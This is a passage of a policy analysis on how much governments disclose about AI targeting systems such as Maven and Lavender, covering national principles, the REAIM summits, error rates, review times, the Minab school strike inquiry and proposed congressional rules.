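In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", requires that the department's own "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", with transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The United States reused this wording in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it launched in 2023 and which 54 states had endorsed by early 2025. The declaration says military AI should have methods and data "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Endorsing states also undertook to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". This commits them to some public disclosure, but each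 government decides what is appropriate and could comply by publishing only a list of training courses.

In its 2021 principle of "explainability and traceability", NATO calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent" but does not say to whom. It expects reviews at NATO or national level to help meet this standard, so the likely audience is officials and auditors.

Explainability can be a demanding standard even for insiders. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who said he was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". He wanted to follow the critical parts of the process without having to understand what every "neuron" was doing. That might be enough to run a system, but she argues that investigators need some explanation to establish whether the machine or the person was at fault.

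The current US administration has not extended transparency to the public. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name for itself, issued an AI strategy with a classified annex. The word "transparent" appears once in the strategy, which praises "transparent metrics for results" as a way to spur competition between small teams. Officials must measure how much staff use AI and how it affects their missions, and report monthly to the deputy secretary on the main projects. The strategy does not commit to publishing any of this information and does not mention the 2020 principles.

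The strategy lists data sharing, testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. It deals with "responsible AI" separately, rejecting models with "ideological 'tuning'" and calling for contracts that permit "any lawful use". Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats responsible AI itself as a blocker, which goes a little further than the text. The strategy also creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. If the board waives tests, overseers will have fewer results to ask for, whatever their security clearance.

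### Britain's broader promise

On paper, the UK Ministry of Defence has gone furthest towards informing the public. Its 2022 principles, reproduced in *The UK's AI Principles*, call absolute transparency about how each system works "neither desirable nor practicable". But they also say that understanding must extend to suppliers, allies and civilians, and that what the ministry's systems do, how it intends to use them and how it ensures good outcomes "should be as transparent as possible". This commitment covers purpose and rules but not data or design. Whether it covers error rates depends on what counts as showing that outcomes are good.

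In 2023, after hearing 35 witnesses, a House of Lords committee found that the ministry's claim to put transparency at the centre of its approach was not yet true, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee accepted that some policy was sensitive but said that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability."

In its reply, the government pointed to the evidence and closed briefings it had given the committee. For classified programmes, it promised to share "suitable information" with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms". This is restricted disclosure, in which the government chooses both the information and the mechanism. The government also said that consulting the general public was not common practice in defence. The committee wanted annual figures for AI spending, but the government cited a practical difficulty, unrelated to security.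 It said it could not easily separate AI spending from the cost of larger programmes, just as one could not easily price the AI in a smartphone.

The ministry did publish its later rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. Outsiders can read how it expects staff to apply the principles, but the rules don't show whether staff comply. Their publication is evidence against the view that all of a military's internal rules on AI must be secret.

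### China and the REAIM summits

China's official papers mostly concern restraint and control. In its December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called on states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage, and it has repeated such appeals at the UN. It was not among the five states that voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. But these appeals do not commit China to publish information about its systems or accept an outside audit, so they give others no way to check whether humans are in control.

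China and the United States have both taken part in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The first, in The Hague in 2023, invited states to write national strategies and principles. The second, in Seoul in 2024, proposed further talks on testing and national oversight. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, produced the most detailed text, which asks states to keep "audit trails and documentation across the life cycle" and to consider digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations (REAIM, 2026). These measures are meant to make systems traceable, and a state could adopt all of them in secret.

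Its section on building confidence between states does encourage governments to share information about their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security". The sharing is voluntary, and its stated purpose is to prevent misunderstanding and escalation. The list does not include error rates, review times or the results of investigations.

Support for even this much has fallen. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that more than 50 states, including China and the United States, endorsed the 2023 text. More than 60 endorsed the 2024 text, but China refused, mainly because of language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In Spain, only 35 of the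 85 states present signed at first. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, without China or the United States. Since the text would have obliged neither to publish anything, their refusal is better evidence of how they regard international rules than of how they regard disclosure.

The United States' *Explanation of vote* against the 2025 UN resolution called the country the "gold standard" for the use of AI, citing the ethical principles its military had adopted. It said the United States would welcome engagement with other nations outside the UN. But the United States has also pulled back there. It declined to sign in Spain, and Just Security reports that work under its own initiative, the Political Declaration, stopped with the change of administration in 2025. That work had included a group on accountability and transparency, led by Canada and Portugal,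 which might have defined "appropriate information".

### What armed forces choose to advertise

Governments that stress secrecy still talk publicly about these systems when it suits them. On 11 March 2026, twelve days into the campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said in a video briefing that AI tools "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. The next day, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described Maven at a Palantir conference. According to Klare, Stanley said the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications, found the unit best placed to strike, and let a commander both identify a target and act on it in one system.

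The British Army similarly publicised ASGARD, an AI-assisted system for finding and striking targets, after trying it during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. It presented the system as a way to strike faster and at longer range.

One can read this publicity as evidence that some disclosure is safe. During a war, Stanley told an enemy what the system was for and what broad categories of data it used. Other armies, and later the Pentagon, would find it hard to argue that such facts must stay secret.

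One can also read these disclosures as limited to what is safe and flattering. Officials spoke about speed, and the White House announced that more than 13,000 targets had been struck in 38 days, but they gave no error rate or review time. Members of Congress had to press for information about the bombing of a school in Minab. Such publicity may also serve a military purpose by showing rivals that American forces are fast.

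The two readings are compatible. The speeches are good evidence that an army can reveal a system's purpose and the general types of data it uses, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it could safely reveal how well the system performs. The speeches also affect what outside experts know. Probasco and colleagues set out to advise commanders on these tools. They based their list of what the tools do largely on proposals and advertising from governments and vendors, and acknowledged that they lacked "exact information about the inner workings".

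### Proposals for graded disclosure

Researchers at several institutes have looked for a position between these extremes, and Marijan's paper brings together many of their ideas. In 2015 SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, suggested that states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons exchange information about their standards and procedures for deploying weapons, and about the degree and type of human control in each system. An army that applied this to decision-support systems would reveal what a reviewer must check and who approves a strike, but could keep its data, signals and cut-off scores secret.

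Writing in 2021 for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre considered how states could build confidence by sharing information about how they test and evaluate military AI. Marijan notes that governments worry about how much detail to share even about testing. But test methods are less sensitive than test results. An army could publish how many targets it samples, who checks them and what definition of "militant" the checkers use, without revealing where the system did badly. If Israel had published these details about its early check on Lavender, outsiders would have known how to interpret the 10 percent figure.

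Writing for UNIDIR in 2022, Ioana Puscas proposed that states set priorities by risk, for example by agreeing on limits where the danger is exceptionally high, as with nuclear weapons. Arthur Holland Michel, also writing for UNIDIR, focused on the people who use the systems and argued in 2020 that responsible use requires systems to be highly understandable and predictable. Militaries could carry out his proposal without disclosing anything to the public.

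Marijan would go further than any of them. She wants a binding treaty with clear red lines. She also wants states to disclose their policies and some technical aspects of their systems so that scientists from other safety-critical fields can comment. Inside the military, she would have teams monitor systems after deployment, recertify them before use in a new environment, and require vendors to document known limitations and biases. She still expects many uses to stay secret, but hopes for "a satisfactory level of translucency" in those that matter most to global security.

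Most of these proposals concern what governments tell one another or their own soldiers, so they don't settle what a legislature or a court should see. The security arguments suggest, roughly, that an army could safely publish a system's purpose, main rules and test methods. It could show cleared overseers detailed error rates, review times and records of individual strikes, but reveal the identity of its sources to only a few of those overseers. Marijan thinks independent third parties are unlikely to evaluate or certify systems in the near term, which would leave the checking to inspectors, committees and courts that belong to the same state as the army.

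## Where the two sides part: law, error rates and the Minab school strike

If a state's own bodies check its targeting software, it matters how much choice the law leaves the state about what it finds out and whom it tells. Of the several duties in international law relevant to this software, most require a state to find things out, and lawyers disagree about whether any requires it to inform the public.

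### What the law requires a state to know and to tell

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty protecting civilians in war, requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Reviewers of a targeting tool would need to know roughly how often it is wrong. But the article doesn't specify what records they must keep or require the state to show its findings to a legislature or the public. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own rules.

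Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. Some read it narrowly and argue that software that only advises a human is not a means of warfare, just as a map is not. Others read it more widely and argue that software that determines which people an army considers killing is part of its method of fighting, even if a human signs the order.

The duty to take precautions, in Article 57, applies more widely because most states accept it as customary law. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of an American strike on an Iranian school, argues that their data must at least be reasonably current. A commander who relies on software presumably must also know enough about its errors to decide how carefully to check the targets it proposes. Good records would help prove that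 the commander knew this, but Article 57 doesn't expressly require them. It does require attackers to give civilians effective warning of an attack that may affect them, if circumstances permit, but that duty doesn't extend to telling them about the software.

The United States judges the legality of a strike by whether the attacker believed, reasonably and in good faith, that the target was lawful. Nobody can apply that test without knowing what the officers knew and how they checked it. This makes evidence of both more important, although an investigator with a security clearance could examine it in private.

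States must also investigate war crimes that their forces may have committed, and the Pentagon's own instructions require staff to report and investigate possible violations. Just Security concludes that a "publicly disclosed investigation is not optional". The case for investigating is strong, but the case for publishing the findings is weaker, because the rules Just Security cites concern investigating, reporting within the military and prosecuting. The customary duty to investigate also concerns war crimes, and Just Security doubts that the school strike was one under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, because an outdated database entry is not evidence of intent. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic, because US military law allows that charge for negligence. Courts-martial are normally open, so a trial might make some of the evidence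 public.

Human rights law comes closest to requiring publication. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives victims a right to an effective remedy. It also protects a right to receive information. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, reads that right as covering information held by governments, with exceptions for national security. In General Comment 36 (2018), the committee said states should in general disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and how they identify targets, and must investigate suspected unlawful killings in war.

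An army that followed this advice would probably have to publish its main rules and its definition of a militant, but not its code. But the committee's comments are not binding, and it used the word "should" rather than "must" about disclosure. The United States and Israel have also long maintained that the Covenant does not apply to their actions outside their own territory. Many human rights lawyers reject that position, but no court can force either country to give it up.

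### What error rates and review times would tell people

If Israel had published the disputed figures that its officers gave to +972 Magazine, readers could have made two correct but potentially misleading calculations. The officers said that Lavender had marked 37,000 people, 10 percent of them wrongly, and that each review took 20 seconds. A reader could calculate that Lavender had marked 3,700 people in error, and that reviewing the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks for one person.

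If the army's sample was 300 people, the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people, because of sampling error alone. The definition of a militant could matter more. If a stricter definition excluded another 5 in every 100 people, the error rate would be 15 percent, or 5,550 people. The checkers could also easily have repeated the software's mistake if they read the same intercepted messages that had raised a man's score.

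None of these numbers is a count of the dead. If the army attacked 10,000 of the people on the list and the errors were evenly spread, it would have attacked 1,000 people by mistake. The actual number could have been lower, because later checks would have removed some errors, or higher, because civilians who did not know they were on a list had no reason to hide and may have been easier to find at home. The error rate also leaves out the relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people the system identified correctly.

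The review time is even less certain. The Washington Post reported a range of three minutes to five hours per person, so reviewing 37,000 people would take between 1,850 hours and 185,000 hours, the latter being about 90 years of full-time work. An average would not show that range, so a median and the share of reviews lasting under a minute would be more useful.

Even then, review time is only a rough guide to whether people are checking the system's proposals. A reviewer who approves 500 in a row may have an excellent system or may have stopped thinking. An army could find out which by mixing in targets it knows to be false and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test screeners with images of weapons. This would measure automation bias far more directly than timing reviews could.

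The best-known accuracy figures for Maven have been reported inconsistently. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing the system correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its score fell to 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times attributes the same figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, but presents them as Maven's accuracy on "objects" overall. A result about tanks has been generalized to all objects, which happens more easily when there is no official version of the figures that defines what was measured.

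The 60 percent figure also can't be compared with Lavender's 90 percent, because they measure different things. Suppose there are 100 tanks in an area, and the software finds 60 of them but also marks 10 lorries as tanks. It has found 60 percent of the tanks, but only 10 of its 70 proposals, or 14 percent, are wrong. The 60 percent figure helps in judging how many threats the software misses, while the 14 percent is more useful for judging the risk to civilians. The tests are also old, so they are weak evidence about the software that the United States used against Iran in 2026.

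The human score is still valuable because it shows that people make mistakes too and gives readers a standard for judging the software. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would apply a similar standard to autonomous weapons. It would ban them from killing without appropriate human judgement, and the defence secretary could waive the ban only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators.

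An enemy could make some use of the snow figure by moving its tanks in bad weather. The overall 60 percent figure would help it much less, because armies already hide their tanks. Air Force Times' report, which draws on Ukrainian drone companies, quoted a source who said automatic targeting caught fewer than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged".

The Pentagon treats some totals as safe to disclose. At a briefing in the first week of the Iran war, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, refused to discuss "quantities", apparently of munitions, citing operational security. But Defense One's *Hegseth* (2026) reports that he also said US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a court a sworn declaration in June for a lawsuit against xAI. He said that a version of the company's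 chatbot, Grok, had contributed to Maven workflows that had helped to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

That works out at one target every three minutes, but it doesn't show how long each review took, because hundreds of people may have been working in parallel and staff had prepared many of the targets long before. If the Pentagon can reveal how many targets it struck in four days, it is hard to see why publishing a yearly total of review hours would endanger anyone. The rate at which reviewers catch false targets is more sensitive, because knowing it would help an enemy plan decoys. An army could reasonably publish its annual error rate after a delay, alongside its rules and test methods, and give the results of its tests on reviewers only to overseers with security clearance.

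### The strike on the Minab school

That arrangement depends on overseers receiving the information withheld from the public. The United States has institutions that can receive it, including committees with security clearance, a congressional auditor and military lawyers, and in 2026 they had a serious case to examine.

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, including 123 children, none older than 13. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 it became a separate school with its own fence, public entrances and painted walls. According to Just Security's legal analysis, commercial satellite images showed the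 change, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as military. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but the missiles that struck the school were Tomahawks, which Iran does not have.

In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. They asked whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?", as quoted in TechFinitive's *Is the military’s use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*. The news site Semafor published an unofficial answer on 18 March. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that the base was probably on a target list compiled over decades and that the military mostly used AI to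 find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database.

This account was plausible, but some of the sources were describing how such lists usually work, not what they knew about this strike. A later investigation by the Los Angeles Times, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. US doctrine includes a further, optional check on the accuracy of intelligence, called target vetting,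 but it remains unclear whether anyone used it here.

A preliminary military inquiry soon found that US forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then gave the full inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the general submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command held on to it. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

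In July, lawmakers publicly demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the school strike probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In a letter to Hegseth on 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the analyst's concerns had gone unheeded, where the report was in the review process and who still had to sign it off. Kaine (2026) cited "public reporting" for the analyst's warning, which suggests that he learned of it from the press and not from the Pentagon.

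More of the inquiry leaked in September. According to Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), Bloomberg reported that investigators had found a series of failures, including outdated information that still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) added that officials had known within hours that the US military was responsible. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an interest in the story, but it attributed this claim to officials involved in the inquiry. According to Airwars, the United States had still not officially admitted harming civilians as of June.

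In October, sources said top Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon still had not released its findings on 26 November. By then, media reports citing US officials had blamed "an over-reliance on AI", outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

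That seems to conflict with Semafor's headline, but both accounts could be true. A person may have failed to update the database years earlier, and staff may then have trusted Maven's output without asking how old the underlying record was. Only the inquiry's evidence could show what "over-reliance" means here, because the term could describe a planner who skipped a check or one who wrongly believed the software had done it.

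Supporters of restricted disclosure could reasonably say that Minab does not count against their model, because the Pentagon apparently didn't follow it, and that Congress needs stronger powers to obtain reports in confidence. But lawmakers' pressure on the Pentagon relied heavily on facts leaked to the press. Without those leaks, fewer lawmakers would have known what to ask for, and voters would have had little reason to care whether lawmakers got an answer. Closed oversight seems to need at least enough publicity to show that something has gone wrong and that a report on it exists.

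Publicity isn't sufficient either. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the target database system. More than five years later, the system's replacement was still behind schedule.

### What Congress may require

Senators have tried to obtain the school report through their draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The draft would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he turned over details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026).

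Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that the Senate draft would also require AI systems used in targeting to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would test them in realistic conditions and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The office responsible for the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

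The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would also extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that supports or recommends decisions about force, including planning and target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the defence analyst Bryan Clark calls this a "big change".

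Most of this would improve traceability inside the Pentagon, and some of the information would reach Congress. Neither Liang nor Just Security's survey of the bills mentions a duty to publish error rates or review times, and the survey lists transparency among the remaining gaps. According to the survey, few of the senators' proposals specifically require reports on harm to civilians. A repository of system failures might therefore miss a case like Minab if the software worked as designed and passed on a false record.

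None of this was law by late October. A Senate vote to move towards debating the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, and LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records another motion on 27 July. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong rules on AI. The two chambers usually vote on a compromise text in December or January.

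### Whether Minab is an argument for publishing AI designs

The known faults behind the Minab strike were an old label, a note in an unconnected tool and a check that staff were free to skip. Nothing known about the strike suggests that publishing Maven's code or model design would have saved the school. Lawfare also blames bad data, and argues that the US military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm but lacks the commitment to use them. On this reading, the public needs to see inquiries into strikes, along with the rules on how old a target record may be, how often someone must check it against new images, and whether vetting is compulsory before a planned attack. An enemy would gain little from most of this information, though an exact schedule of checks might help it time a deception.

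This reply is a good argument against disclosing technical design, but it doesn't make the AI irrelevant. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether a system mistook the school for a military target is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. A planner with a day to spend on one building might find the school by searching online, but one with hundreds of buildings to approve may have to trust the database. Review times and the rules for using Maven are therefore relevant to the Minab strike even if the software made no mistake, and an inquiry could report on both without explaining how the software works.
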